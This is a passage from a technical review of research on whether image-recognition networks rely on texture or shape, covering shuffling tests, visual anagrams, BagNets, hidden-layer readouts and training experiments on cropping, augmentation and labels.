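They also mention that some modern training methods resemble shuffling. CutMix, for example, pastes a rectangle from one training picture into another, so the modern ResNet-50 had been trained on pictures with artificial borders. This could explain some of its advantage on shuffled pictures. However, the borders alone hurt the modern ResNet-50 about as much as the basic one, at least on the eight-by-eight grid, where the modern network fell to 55%.

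Shuffling may also remove texture. A network might look for patches of fur 30 pixels wide. An unshuffled picture has $195^2 = 38{,}025$ positions for such a patch. After the coarse shuffle, about half of these lie within a single piece. After the fine shuffle, each of the 36 pieces has room for only $8^2 = 64$ positions, or 2,304 in all, which is 6% of the original number. Most patches of that size would now contain a border between pieces, so the network's accuracy could collapse even though it never used contours. The check on texture could not detect this because it measured variation in windows only 11 pixels wide.

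Kayyam (2026), in *CNNs Don't See Shape*, objects more generally that neither cue disappears completely, so what remains can still guide the answer. Burgert and colleagues say much the same about their own method. Kayyam adds that removing texture while keeping shape is much easier than the reverse. The test understates reliance on shape if some shape survives the shuffle, and reliance on texture if half of the texture survives the filter, but nobody has shown which error is larger.

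### Which part of the dispute is about words

Geirhos and colleagues concluded that CNNs use local textures instead of global shapes, while Burgert and colleagues conclude that CNNs use local shape. A network might recognise dogs by an eye, a nose and a tuft of fur, wherever these appear. Burgert and colleagues would say it relies mostly on local shape. Kayyam would not accept this as recognition by shape. *Position: Evidence and Implications of Texture Bias in Deep Neural Networks*, the paper behind Kayyam's slides, argues that evidence for shape bias usually reflects such fragments. These researchers could agree on how this network works and still disagree on whether to call it texture-biased.

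The word "bias" causes a similar confusion, because the title of the 2019 paper uses it to mean a preference, while Burgert and colleagues tested reliance. Burgert and colleagues also reject the idea that texture bias is an "inherent", or fixed, property of CNNs. On this point they disagree with Kayyam, who attributes the bias to the architecture, but not with Geirhos and colleagues, who had already changed the preference of a ResNet-50 by retraining it on Stylized-ImageNet.

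The removal tests also leave two factual disagreements unresolved. The first is whether damaging surface patterns hurts a network's performance more than damaging small contours by the same amount. Settling this would require removing contours of a given size without disturbing patterns of the same size, and there may be no way to do that. The second is how much networks use the arrangement of the whole object, which researchers can test without deciding where texture ends and local shape begins.

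### The same pieces in two arrangements

Doshi and colleagues made pairs of pictures, called visual anagrams, in which both pictures contain the same 16 square pieces in different positions. For example, the pieces might form a wolf in one picture and an elephant in the other. A network that ignores where the pieces are has to give both pictures the same label.

To make them, the researchers adapted a method based on a diffusion model, an image generator that starts with random noise and removes it step by step. At each step, the model estimates the noise twice, once for the picture as a wolf and once for the rearranged picture as an elephant. The method moves the second estimate back into the original order, adds it to the first, and uses the sum to correct the picture. After many steps, the same pieces form a wolf in one order and an elephant in the other. All the pictures look like simple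 black paintings on grey, so colour doesn't help identify the animal.

There are nine animals and 72 pairs. A network gets credit for a pair only if it labels both pictures correctly:

$$\text{configural shape score} = \frac{\text{pairs with both pictures right}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

This score is much stricter than ordinary accuracy. A network that got 60% of the single pictures right, with independent errors, would score 36%, and guessing would score $1/9^2$, or about 1.2%.

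Doshi and colleagues gave this test to the same 86 networks as the masked conflict pictures. The table shows some of the scores.

| Network | Type and training | Score |
|---|---|---|
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | Transformer, pictures with captions | 77.8% |
| EVA-CLIP (giant) | Transformer, pictures with captions | 77.8% |
| DINOv2 (base) | Transformer, pictures without labels | 61.1% |
| ViT-B/16 | Transformer, ImageNet labels | 23.6% |
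| ResNet-50 | CNN, ImageNet labels | 16.7% |
| BagNet-33 | CNN limited to patches of 33 pixels | 5.5% |

The best networks come close to the human score. Doshi and colleagues measured the human score by showing people each picture for 750 milliseconds, followed by noise, and asking them to choose from nine icons. ResNet-50 got only 12 of the 72 pairs right, but that is well above chance, so it makes some use of arrangement.

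Even networks with poor scores often get one picture of a pair right, which Doshi and colleagues offer as evidence that ResNet-50's problem isn't just an inability to recognise animals in black paint. The three BagNets, which can use information from across the borders between pieces but not from much further away, scored between 1.4% and 5.5%. This makes it less likely that a network could identify each animal from the places where two pieces meet, without taking in the whole. Small differences in score mean little with only 72 pairs, and the gap between ResNet-50 and the ordinary ViT-B/16 is five pairs. But when the researchers repeated the test with 1,440 pairs, the new scores correlated with the old ones at 0.99.

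SigLIP and the ordinary ViT-B/16 have similar architectures and similar accuracy on ImageNet, about 75% and 76%, yet SigLIP's score is more than three times as high. So neither accuracy nor a transformer's ability to connect distant patches guarantees that a network uses the whole arrangement. Doshi and colleagues credit training objectives that link small parts of a picture to the whole. DINOv2, for instance, learns to give a small crop the same description as a larger view of the same picture. This explanation is plausible, but these networks were also trained on far more pictures than ImageNet contains, and the comparison doesn't separate the two causes. Architecture also has some effect. Versions of ViT-B/16 trained on labels scored about 51% when they used rotary position encoding, which represents where patches lie relative to one another.

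The researchers also restricted which patches could exchange information in a middle layer of DINOv2. The score dropped sharply when they limited each patch to patches one or two steps away, but hardly changed when they blocked those neighbours and allowed only more distant patches. This is stronger evidence than the scores alone, because it shows that the network's correct answers depend on long-range connections.

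The anagram score only loosely follows the conflict test, with a correlation of 0.64 with shape bias across the 86 networks. Training on stylised pictures raised shape bias a great deal but hardly changed the anagram score. The score also doesn't measure how much a network relies on arrangement. A network may be able to use the arrangement of the pieces to identify an animal when the pieces alone aren't enough, but not rely on it for ordinary photographs.

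### Finding the intact picture

*Does resistance to style-transfer equal Global Shape Bias?* uses an odd-one-out test that requires no labels. Each trial has one picture from ImageNet and two scrambled versions of it. A program makes the scrambled versions by adjusting random noise to match the original's Gram matrices, which preserves its local patterns but not its layout. The researchers compared the network's internal lists of numbers for the three pictures, much as Tartaglini and colleagues did, and counted a trial as correct if the intact picture's list differed most from the other two. Guessing would be right a third of the time.

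Thirty-two people saw the three pictures for 800 milliseconds and had to pick the one that was different. They were right in 85.5% of 16,800 trials. The ordinary ResNet-50 scored 69.4% on the 2,400 sets of pictures, while the one trained on Stylized-ImageNet scored 52.6%, despite its high shape bias. Transformers trained on labels did no better overall, with 54.8% for ViT-B and 70.9% for the smaller ViT-S.

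ResNet-50 does better here than on the anagrams, even allowing for the different chance levels, probably because the task is easier. Its internal description only has to change when the layout changes, whereas the anagrams require it to name the right animal from the layout. The scrambled pictures may also share traces of the program that made them, which would help a network group them for the wrong reason. The same problem affects a training experiment in the paper, in which a ResNet-50 learned to put scrambled pictures in separate classes and then scored 98.6%. It may have learned to recognise the program's output rather than the layout.

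The highest score without such special training was 93.7%, from a ViT-B trained as a masked autoencoder, which learns by filling in hidden parts of pictures. Doshi and colleagues think this training alone is not enough for good results on anagrams. Filling in pixels requires a network to keep track of where things are, but not necessarily to connect their layout with a kind of animal.

Both groups did find that position matters inside the network. In the odd-one-out study, a small program could still work out a patch's original position from the deep layers of the masked autoencoder, but had much more trouble with the ViT trained on labels. In *When Models See Wholes*, Doshi, Fel and colleagues (2026) report that networks with high anagram scores also preserve the positions of patches into their deeper layers, and that long-range connections change how the network represents what each patch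 contains.

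## Small-patch models and readouts of hidden layers

A ResNet-50 fails most of the visual anagrams but labels about three quarters of ImageNet's validation photographs correctly, so classifying ImageNet evidently doesn't require much information about how the parts of an image are arranged. To find out how little is needed, researchers have built classifiers that ignore arrangement. Others have examined the hidden layers of ordinary networks, which may contain information about shape that the networks' answers don't reflect.

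### A classifier on texture statistics

In *Texture Synthesis Using Convolutional Neural Networks*, Gatys, Ecker and Bethge (2015) trained a linear classifier for each layer of a trained VGG-19 to label ImageNet photographs from their Gram matrices. These matrices, which style transfer also uses, record how strongly each pair of filters responds at the same places, but not where those places are. Each classifier scores every class by a weighted sum of the matrix entries. The classifier for the last pooling layer had the right label among its five most likely answers for 87.7% of the validation photographs (its top-5 accuracy), compared with 88.6% for VGG-19 itself. So a classifier can discard the positions at that layer and lose less than one percentage point of accuracy.

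Geirhos and colleagues cite this result as a sign that texture alone could be enough for ImageNet, but it is weaker evidence than it seems. In the last pooling layer of VGG-19, each response can depend on a region 268 pixels wide, which is wider than the 224-pixel picture. A filter there could in principle respond to the outline of a whole cat, and the Gram matrix would then record that the outline was present. Gatys and colleagues observed that pictures synthesised from deeper layers preserve the layout of larger regions. The matrix is also very detailed, with 131,328 different entries for a layer with only 25,088 responses.

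### Adding up small patches

Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, avoided this problem by limiting how much of the picture each response can depend on. Their networks, called BagNets, are ResNet-50s with most of the 3×3 filters replaced by 1×1 filters. Each response in the last layer therefore depends on a patch at most 9, 17 or 33 pixels wide, depending on the version.

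A BagNet turns each patch $x_m$ into a list of 2,048 numbers, $f(x_m)$, and computes the evidence for class $k$ as a weighted sum of them. The score for the whole picture is the average over all $M$ patches:

$$z_k = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} w_k \cdot f(x_m)$$

The softmax then converts the scores into probabilities. Because the average ignores where the patches are, five loose bicycle wheels would give more evidence for "bicycle" than a photograph of a complete bicycle.

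The table shows the top-5 accuracies that Geirhos and colleagues report, next to the accuracy on the first guess. The first-guess accuracies for the BagNets come from Doshi and colleagues.

| Network | Patch as a share of the picture | Top-5 accuracy | First guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet-9 | 0.2% | 70.0% | 41.4% |
| BagNet-17 | 0.6% | 80.3% | 55.1% |
| BagNet-33 | 2.2% | 86.4% | 61.3% |
| ResNet-50 | no such limit | 92.9% | 76.1% |

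Five random guesses would include the right label 0.5% of the time. BagNet-17 has about the same top-5 accuracy as AlexNet, the network that started the deep learning boom in 2012. It does better than the best older systems that counted hand-designed local features, which reached about 75%. The BagNets compare less well when only the first guess counts. BagNet-33 is then 15 percentage points behind ResNet-50, more than twice the gap in top-5 accuracy.

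Because the score is a simple average, Brendel and Bethge could see which patches give the most evidence for a class. Many of these patches are not surface patterns. The strongest patches for flamingos show their beaks, and those for grooms show where the suit meets the neck. For the tench, a large fish, they often show human fingers against a greenish background, because people tend to hold the fish up for the camera. Most of the evidence lies along the outlines of objects or on details such as eyes and legs. The BagNets therefore show that local information is enough to classify many ImageNet images. This is a broader claim than saying that texture is enough, because local information includes small parts of objects. The 9-pixel version is probably the closest to a test of texture and colour, since a patch of that size is rarely large enough to contain a beak.

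The fingers also show why this rule is a shortcut. It works on ImageNet because the validation photographs contain the same anglers, but a tench in a pond has no fingers around it. BagNets also fail almost all the anagrams. An ordinary ResNet-50 could learn nearly the same rule, because a three-by-three filter with zero outer weights behaves like a filter that covers one position. So ImageNet and the training objective allow both networks to take this shortcut, but only the ResNet-50 has an alternative. To show that ordinary networks take it, one has to compare how they behave.

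### Do ordinary networks add up patches?

In one of several such comparisons, Brendel and Bethge scrambled photographs with the texture synthesis method of Gatys and colleagues, which keeps the local patterns but destroys the layout. VGG-16's accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%, although people find many of the scrambled pictures hard to recognise. But the method preserves the statistics of a VGG network's own filters, so VGG-16 is the kind of network least likely to be affected. The method fails with ResNets, and nobody fully understands why, so this test provides no evidence about ResNet-50.

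Another comparison relies on the patches in a BagNet contributing independently to the score. Suppose that covering a bicycle's wheel lowers the score for "bicycle" by 2 and covering the saddle lowers it by 1. In a BagNet, covering both lowers it by exactly 3, as long as the two are more than a patch apart. In a network that needs both parts to recognise a bicycle, the score might fall by 3 whether one or both are covered. Brendel and Bethge covered a quarter of each picture with a grid of separate squares and compared the total drop in score with the sum of the drops from covering each square alone. For VGG-16, the two were close when the squares were more than 30 pixels wide. They differed more for deeper and more accurate networks.

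They also used a BagNet to predict which parts of a picture matter to other networks. When they covered the 100 small squares that BagNet-17 ranked highest, about 13% of the picture, ResNet-50's probability for its leading class fell to 0.26 on average. The best of four standard methods, all of which had access to ResNet-50's weights, lowered it only to 0.38. This shows that the two networks depend on the same places, but not that they combine information from those places in the same way. An eye matters both to a network that adds up patches and to one that checks whether the eye is above a nose.

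These results suggest that VGG-16 works much like a BagNet and that ResNet-50 does so in part. Brendel and Bethge conclude that many networks follow such a strategy "at least in part".

This conclusion can be reconciled with the finding of Burgert and colleagues that a ResNet-50 keeps only 28% of its accuracy when a picture is cut into pieces about 37 pixels wide and the pieces are shuffled. Changing the order of patches shouldn't affect a network that merely adds them up, but the cuts also destroy patches. About 65% of all possible 9-pixel patches lie entirely within one piece, compared with 37% of 17-pixel patches and only 2% of 33-pixel patches. A BagNet-33 would therefore lose almost all of its usual evidence.

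The shuffling result counts against the idea that ResNet-50 relies mainly on very small patches, because most such patches survive the shuffling. But it doesn't show whether the network adds up 33-pixel patches or follows longer contours. Testing the BagNets on the same shuffled pictures would show how much accuracy drops for a network that uses only patches, but Burgert and colleagues didn't include them.

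### Reading shape from hidden layers

All these tests treat the network's final answer as the thing to explain. A *linear readout* tests an earlier stage. Researchers freeze a trained network, record the activity $h$ of one hidden layer for each picture, and train a small classifier on it:

$$q = \text{softmax}(Vh + b)$$

Only the weights $V$ and $b$ change during this training. If the readout then correctly predicts the shape category of new pictures, the layer contains information about shape in a form that a weighted sum can extract.

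In their 2019 study of texture bias, Hermann and colleagues did this with the conflict pictures. They trained one readout to name the shape category and another to name the texture category. The table compares the results with the answers networks of the same kind gave on their own. Guessing among the 16 categories would be correct 6.25% of the time.

| | Shape | Texture |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, readout from last convolutional layer | 77.9% | 65.6% |
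| AlexNet, own answers | 19.3% | 32.1% |
| ResNet-50, readout before final pooling | 66.2% | 80.9% |
| ResNet-50, own answers | 16.3% | 41.1% |

Shape was easier to read out than texture throughout AlexNet's convolutional layers, although AlexNet more often classified images by texture. ResNet-50 also retained a good deal of shape information almost to its output. Hermann and colleagues trained these networks on the centre of each photograph instead of on random crops, which made their texture bias slightly weaker than that of standard networks, but the difference is too small to explain the results.

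The gap between the readouts and the networks' answers comes partly from their training. The readouts learned from conflict pictures with 16 categories, while the networks learned from ordinary photographs with 1,000 classes. Training on the same kind of picture used in the test gave the readouts an advantage. But this advantage applies to both texture and shape, and in AlexNet the order of the two cues reversed.

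Shape and texture vary independently in these pictures, so a readout can't identify the shape from the texture, but it might still use small fragments of contour. Hermann and colleagues have some evidence against this, since a BagNet-17 trained directly on the conflict pictures learned to classify their textures better than their shapes. They infer that classifying the shapes requires global features, although a lower score for shape doesn't show that local fragments are useless.

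Shape became harder to read out near the output of both networks. In ResNet-50, the drop came at the final pooling step, which averages each filter's response over all positions in the image. A readout after this step is equivalent to one before it that uses the same weights at every position, so some loss is built into the design. AlexNet's last layers instead combine all positions with learned weights. In these layers, shape became harder to read out while texture became easier, which suggests that training on ImageNet favoured texture at this stage.

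Hermann and colleagues also checked which pictures the networks represent as similar, without training any weights. For each conflict picture, they found the five pictures that produced the most similar activity. In ResNet-50's last hidden layer, these neighbours mostly matched its texture in 60.5% of cases and its shape in 4.3%. In AlexNet's last convolutional layer, neither was true in about three quarters of cases, although a readout from a layer of this kind had recovered the shape 78% of the time. A readout can evidently pick out information that accounts for very little of the difference in activity between pictures.

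### Information a network contains and information it uses

An accurate readout of shape from a hidden layer doesn't show that the network uses shape. In ResNet-50, for example, the last hidden layer has 2,048 units, and the network computes each of its 1,000 class scores as a weighted sum of their activities. The activities can therefore change in at least 1,048 independent directions without changing any score. If information about shape lay only in those directions, a readout could recover it perfectly even though it had no effect on the network's answer.

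A poor readout score also doesn't show that the information is missing, since the network's later layers may extract it in ways that a weighted sum can't. But a more powerful readout may compute much of the answer itself. *Shape or Texture* (Islam, Kowal and colleagues, 2021), for example, trained readouts to mark which pixels of a photograph belong to an object, and scored them from 0 to 100 by their overlap with the true region. A one-layer readout of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet scored 70.6, and a three-layer readout scored 79.8. A three-layer readout scored 58.0 even when the ResNet-50 had random weights.

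The ImageNet network's score of 79.8 is close to the 82.2 of a network trained entirely for this task, so Islam and colleagues conclude that ImageNet training produces almost all the shape information the task needs. But a readout can find an animal's region by its fur as well as by its outline. When they replaced the textures in the test pictures, the ImageNet network's score fell to 45.7. Part of the fall probably happened because the pictures were unfamiliar, but the score would also fall if the readout had been using texture to locate the shape.

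### Counting units for shape and texture

Islam and colleagues also estimated how many of a network's units encode each cue. They made pairs of images with the same shape by giving one photograph two different textures, and pairs with the same texture by applying one texture to different photographs. If a unit encodes shape, its responses to the two images in a shape pair should correlate across many pairs. The researchers added up the correlations for each cue and used a softmax to divide the units among shape, texture and a remainder.

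Of the 2,048 units in the last stage of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, the method assigned 349 to shape and 692 to texture. In one trained on Stylized-ImageNet, it assigned 536 to shape and 477 to texture. In the ImageNet network, the share for shape rose from 12.5% in the first stage to 17.0% in the last. AlexNet's share for shape peaked at its last convolutional stage and then fell from 21.7% to 18.0%, while its share for texture rose from 23.8% to 30.6%. This agrees with the readouts of Hermann and colleagues, though Islam and colleagues used a different method and different pictures.

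The absolute numbers mean much less. The method assigned 276 units to shape in BagNet-9, whose units each respond to a patch at most nine pixels across. Islam and colleagues define shape as an object's silhouette, and a unit limited to such a small patch cannot encode the silhouette of a horse. The figure is high partly because the two pictures in a shape pair also share small edges and patches of light and dark, and partly because a softmax never assigns a share of zero. The ordinary ResNet-50 has only 73 more shape units than BagNet-9. Islam and colleagues acknowledge that the totals depend on the settings they chose, and consider the comparisons between networks more reliable.

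Islam and colleagues tested whether these units matter by setting some of them to zero and measuring how well a readout could still label each pixel with the right kind of object. For the ImageNet network, the overlap score fell from 50.9 to 38.0 without the 300 units most specific to shape, to 37.6 without the 300 most specific to texture, and to 40.0 without 300 of the remaining units. The loss therefore seems to depend mainly on how many units are removed, though Islam and colleagues take drops like the first two as evidence that shape and texture are the two most important factors.

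The network trained on stylised pictures lost more when its shape units were removed, falling from 53.7 to 25.8. However, its starting score matches that reported for a three-layer readout, while the other network's score of 50.9 matches a one-layer readout, so the two may not have had the same kind of readout. The experiment also measures only what a readout does with the units, not whether the network's own answer to a photograph would change.

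### Inside networks that recognise anagrams

Changing the activity inside a network and then checking its answers gives better evidence of what the network uses. Doshi and colleagues did this by restricting which patches could exchange information inside DINOv2. Limiting the exchange to nearby patches did the most damage in the middle layers and much less in the early and late ones. They suggest that the early layers describe each patch mostly by itself, the middle layers revise that description using information from distant patches, and the late layers collect the results. The same restriction had less effect on the ordinary ViT-B/16, which scores much lower on anagrams.

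A ResNet-50 has no such exchange between patches to block, so Doshi and colleagues instead measured how similar its internal descriptions of two pictures were at each layer. They used 60 pairs of each of three kinds: anagram pairs, which showed different animals made from the same pieces; pairs that showed different animals made from different pieces; and pairs that showed the same animal made from different pieces.

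In the early layers of EVA-CLIP, one of the best networks on anagrams, pictures made of the same pieces were the most similar. Just past the middle, pictures of the same animal started to become more alike, and by the last layers sharing pieces made no difference. In ResNet-50, pictures made of the same pieces remained the most similar at every layer, and showing the same animal made only a slight difference, at the very end.

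Across all the networks, a higher anagram score went with a stronger effect of the animal on the last layer (a correlation of 0.80) and a weaker effect of the pieces (−0.70). This is not very surprising, since a network can hardly recognize both animals in an anagram if its last layer describes the two pictures in the same way. The comparison by layer is more informative, because it shows that the pieces dominate throughout ResNet-50. The arrangement may still leave a trace there, however. In the conflict pictures, too, texture dominated the similarities in ResNet-50's last hidden layer, yet a readout just before the final pooling could still identify the shape in two pictures out of three.

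## Training experiments on what causes the preference for texture

Tests on a trained ResNet-50 can show that texture dominates, but not why training produced that preference. The cause could be the photographs, how engineers prepare them, the training objective or the network's design. To separate these possibilities, researchers train networks that differ in only one of them. Hermann and colleagues did this in their 2019 study of texture bias and concluded that the data matter most. Kayyam attributes the bias to the architecture and predicts that it will last until new architectures replace CNNs that process a picture in a single forward pass.

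### Large letters made of small ones

If a CNN's design made shape hard to learn, the network should perform poorly even when the labels depend on shape alone. Hermann and colleagues tested this with figures introduced by the psychologist David Navon in the 1970s. Each figure is a large letter built from small copies of another letter, such as an H made of S's. The large letter stands for shape and the small one for texture. Both come from the same alphabet, so they differ only in scale.

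The researchers trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 from scratch on 2,875 of these pictures, once to name the large letter and once to name the small one. They tested the networks on large letters built from small letters that hadn't been used as texture during training. Both networks learned to name the large letter at least as accurately as the small one, and AlexNet needed fewer pictures and less training to do so. BagNet-17 did better on the small letters, just as it had learned the textures of the conflict pictures better than their shapes.

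So an ordinary CNN can learn shape easily. But in each run only one of the two letters predicted the label, so the experiment measures how easily a CNN learns each cue by itself. A network might still rely on the small letters if both letters predicted the label.

### Why cropping favours texture

ImageNet networks are rarely trained on whole photographs. Each time a photograph comes up, a program cuts out a random rectangle covering between 8% and 100% of its area and stretches it to the standard size. This gives the network a new view of the same object on every pass through the training set, which improves its accuracy on new pictures.

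Hermann and colleagues suspected that cropping also makes shape less useful. Suppose a cat fills a square in the middle of a photograph, half as wide and half as high as the photograph, and the crops are square too. Every crop then contains some of the cat's fur, but only about 56% of the crops contain its complete outline. If each crop has to cover at least 64% of the photograph, every crop contains the complete outline.

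To test the idea, they trained four networks with random crops and again with a fixed crop from the centre of each photograph.

| | Shape bias, random crops | Shape bias, centre crops | ImageNet accuracy, random crops | ImageNet accuracy, centre crops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 28.2% | 37.5% | 56.4% | 50.7% |
| VGG-16 | 11.2% | 15.8% | 71.8% | 62.5% |
| ResNet-50 | 19.5% | 28.4% | 76.6% | 70.7% |
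| Inception-ResNet v2 | 23.1% | 27.9% | 80.3% | 77.3% |

Random crops lowered shape bias in all four networks. In ResNet-50 they raised the share of texture answers by about seven points and lowered the share of shape answers by about five.

However, centre crops differ from random crops in more than the visible outline. They show the network the same view of each image on every pass, and they resemble the conflict pictures, which also show whole objects. Hermann and colleagues partly addressed this in another experiment, which kept the random crops but raised their minimum area from 8% to as much as 64%. As the minimum area increased, shape bias rose and ImageNet accuracy fell.

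Cropping makes global shape less predictive and barely affects how predictive texture is. The best predictor for cropped photographs therefore relies more on texture than the best predictor for whole ones, so part of ResNet-50's preference for texture comes from a data gap that engineers introduced. Cropping may also explain a little of the disagreement over removal tests. Burgert and colleagues trained their basic ResNet-50 on crops of at least 30% of the picture, which should have made it rely somewhat less on texture than the standard network does.

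### Colour distortion, blur and noise

Most photographs in large collections show well-lit scenes, whereas people see objects in all kinds of light. Hermann and colleagues therefore altered half of the training pictures to resemble natural variation. With random crops, adding noise raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 19.5% to 30.7%, the largest effect of any single alteration. Rotating the pictures by quarter turns made no difference. They then combined several changes, and each row of the table keeps the changes from the rows above it.

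| Training | Shape bias | Shape answers | Texture answers | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 19.5% | 11.7% | 48.4% | 76.6% |
| Colour distortion | 25.8% | 15.3% | 44.2% | 76.9% |
| Blur and noise | 36.1% | 20.1% | 35.5% | 75.9% |
| Crops of at least 64% | 48.7% | 29.1% | 30.7% | 73.5% |
| Alterations more frequent | 55.2% | 33.3% | 27.1% | 72.0% |
| Three times as many passes | 62.2% | 38.3% | 23.3% | 71.1% |

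The last network classified images by shape more often than by texture, although it had the same architecture as the first and learned from the same labelled photographs. Its shape answers more than tripled, and the share of answers that matched either cue stayed at about 60%, so it had not merely become worse at recognising textures.

Blur and noise damage fine patterns more than large outlines, so it makes sense that they push a network towards shape. Colour distortion leaves surface patterns largely intact, but a network that has learned to ignore colour still gives fewer texture answers. This supports the objection by Burgert and colleagues that colour contributed to the "texture" in the conflict pictures, although the drop is only about four percentage points.

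ImageNet accuracy fell by 5.5 points over the whole series. Giving up a useful cue may not explain this drop, because colour distortion did not lower accuracy and much of the drop came with the larger crops, which also reduce the variety of views. The table therefore can't show how much of ResNet-50's accuracy depends on texture.

In a separate experiment, Hermann and colleagues also found that ResNet-50s trained to sort photographs into 16 broad categories had a higher shape bias when the optimiser changed the weights in larger steps. They suggest that larger steps make training noisier, which may act somewhat like noise in the pictures.

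### Training without labels

The labels are another possible cause. ImageNet includes many dog breeds, which often have similar shapes, so a network has to use their coats to tell them apart. It might then rely on texture for other classes too. Hermann and colleagues tested this by training networks on objectives that don't use labels. They then froze the convolutional layers, trained new final layers on ImageNet's labels and gave each network the conflict test.

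One of these objectives is to work out whether a picture has been rotated by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees. Another, called Exemplar, is to give different crops of the same photograph similar internal descriptions. BigBiGAN trains an image generator together with a network that describes images. SimCLR, like Exemplar, matches altered versions of the same photograph, but it distorts their colours and blurs them as well as cropping them. Because these alterations might reduce texture bias on their own, the researchers also trained a ResNet-50 on ordinary labels with the same alterations and for just as long.

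| ResNet-50 trained on | Shape bias | Shape answers | Texture answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | 21.9% | 13.5% | 48.2% |
| Rotation | 32.3% | 14.2% | 29.8% |
| Exemplar | 14.4% | 7.5% | 44.7% |
| BigBiGAN | 31.9% | 17.7% | 37.7% |
| SimCLR | 37.0% | 17.3% | 29.4% |
| Labels, with SimCLR's alterations | 40.4% | 23.1% | 34.0% |

SimCLR's higher shape bias comes from the alterations and the longer training rather than from the absence of labels. In the matched control, a network trained on labels with the same alterations had a slightly higher shape bias than SimCLR.

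The network trained on rotation gave hardly more shape answers than the ordinary one. Its shape bias was higher because it gave far fewer texture answers. Hermann and colleagues suggest that a texture that looks the same at every angle doesn't help with this task. The network trained on Exemplar had the lowest shape bias of all, which fits the cropping explanation, since two crops of one cat may share its fur but none of its outline.

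All of these networks still went by texture more often than by shape, but this doesn't fully rule out the labels as a cause, because the final layers learned from the breed labels. Comparing each conflict picture with the five pictures that a network represents most similarly avoids this problem, because it requires no training on labels. In the ResNet-50 trained on rotation, most of these five shared the conflict picture's texture in 42.7% of cases and its shape in 3.3%, so texture can evidently dominate a network's representations without any training on labels.

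### Dog breeds

Ge, Mishra and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Contrastive Learning Using Negative Samples with Diminished Semantics*, offer more direct evidence on breeds. They worked with MoCo-v2, a method similar to SimCLR, which trains a network to describe two versions of a photograph similarly and different photographs differently. To discourage the use of local patterns, they added a third kind of picture, made by cutting random patches from the photograph and tiling them, which preserves fur and colour but destroys the layout. The penalty for each photograph is

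$$-\ln\frac{e^{s_p/\tau}}{e^{s_p/\tau} + e^{\alpha s_t/\tau} + \sum_n e^{s_n/\tau}}$$

Here $s_p$ is the similarity between the descriptions of the photograph's two versions, $s_t$ is the similarity to the tiled picture, and the $s_n$ are the similarities to other photographs. The constant $\tau$ sets how sharply the penalty responds to differences in similarity. Raising $\alpha$ increases the penalty for describing a photograph and its tiled version alike. As Ge and colleagues raised $\alpha$ from 1 to 5, the networks gave steadily more shape answers and fewer texture answers in the conflict test.

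Among the dogs in ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, the share whose breed the network named correctly fell from 72.9% to 67.6% at $\alpha = 3$. The share it recognised as some kind of dog hardly changed, from 97.8% to 97.7%. The network evidently needed some local information to name the breed that it didn't need to recognise a dog. The patches were 16 to 72 pixels wide and could contain an ear or a muzzle as well as fur, so the lost information may not all have been texture.

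This result shows that local patterns help networks recognize breeds, but not that having breeds among the labels causes the texture preference. Testing that would require training two networks on the same photographs, one with a separate label for each breed and one with a single label for all dogs. If the network with the single label had a much higher shape bias, the breed labels would be the cause. Ge and colleagues didn't run this comparison. Hermann and colleagues came close by training ResNet-50s on 16 broad categories, but they didn't train any on the same pictures with finer labels.

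Ge and colleagues also found signs of a learning gap. At $\alpha = 2$, shape bias increased and accuracy on ordinary photographs from ImageNet-100 rose from 77.9% to 79.4%. If the original network had already used local patterns as much as the photographs justified, discouraging it from using them should have lowered its accuracy. However, the tiled pictures may also have helped simply by making training harder. The gain on the full ImageNet was only 0.3 points, and at $\alpha = 3$, accuracy on ImageNet-100 fell to 75.6%, below the original 77.9%.

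Breeds may be only part of a more general explanation. Robert Geirhos suggested to The Register (2019) that datasets like ImageNet may be too simple, since a network that can solve them by detecting textures doesn't need to use shape. The results of Ge and colleagues fit this explanation, because nearly all their networks could recognise a dog as a dog whichever cue they favoured.

### The same network on medical and satellite images

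Burgert and colleagues varied the data far more drastically. They trained ResNet-50s on five datasets of everyday photographs, five of medical images and five of satellite and aerial images, with only cropping and flipping as alterations. They then removed one cue at a time, as in their comparison of networks and people. Because the datasets have different numbers of classes, they corrected for guessing:

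$$\text{relative accuracy} = \frac{A_{\text{altered}} - A_{\text{chance}}}{A_{\text{original}} - A_{\text{chance}}}$$

On a dataset with four equally common classes, for example, guessing gives 25% accuracy, so a network that falls from 85% to 55% has a relative accuracy of $30/60$, or 50%.

The networks for everyday photographs lost the most performance when shuffling destroyed local shape. The networks for medical images depended more on colour, except on chest X-rays, which have none. Those for stained tissue and blood cells also lost a moderate amount of performance without texture. The networks for satellite images depended the most on texture, and also on colour. A field of wheat or a residential area has no characteristic outline, so a network has to rely mostly on texture and colour.

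Earlier training affects how much a network relies on each kind of feature. When Burgert and colleagues started from a ResNet-50 already trained on ImageNet, the resulting networks for satellite images lost up to 20% less accuracy when texture or colour was missing and up to 7% more when shape was missing, but the overall pattern stayed the same.

Some of the differences may come from the test. The largest satellite images are 600 pixels wide, so each piece of a six-by-six grid is 100 pixels wide instead of 37, which is large enough to hold an entire house. A smoothing filter may also erase more of the useful detail from a wheat field than from a dog. Image size can't easily explain the medical results, though, because those images were as large as the everyday photographs.

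The experiment is strong evidence against the idea that a CNN relies on the same cue whatever the data. It can't show what a CNN does when two cues are equally good, because the cues in satellite images of farmland are not.

### Changing the network instead

If convolution caused the preference for texture, replacing it should weaken that preference. Hermann and colleagues compared a ResNet-50 with a version that uses attention in place of every convolution. With attention, the weight that a position gives to its neighbours depends on what they contain instead of being the same everywhere. Shape bias was 20.2% with attention and 23.2% with convolution. However, each position could attend only to a seven-by-seven window, so the attention network was still local. The comparison therefore rules out convolution as the cause but does not rule out locality, which is what Kayyam mainly objects to.

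They also tested the CORNet family, which is modeled on the primate visual system. CORNet-S, the closest match to brain measurements, had a shape bias of 20.3%, about the same as an ordinary ResNet-50. CORNet-R, which has recurrent connections that feed activity back into the network, reached 36.7%, and the simpler CORNet-Z only 14.9%. Kayyam proposes recurrence as one remedy, and CORNet-R's score is mildly encouraging, but the networks differ in several ways, so recurrence may not be the reason for the higher score.

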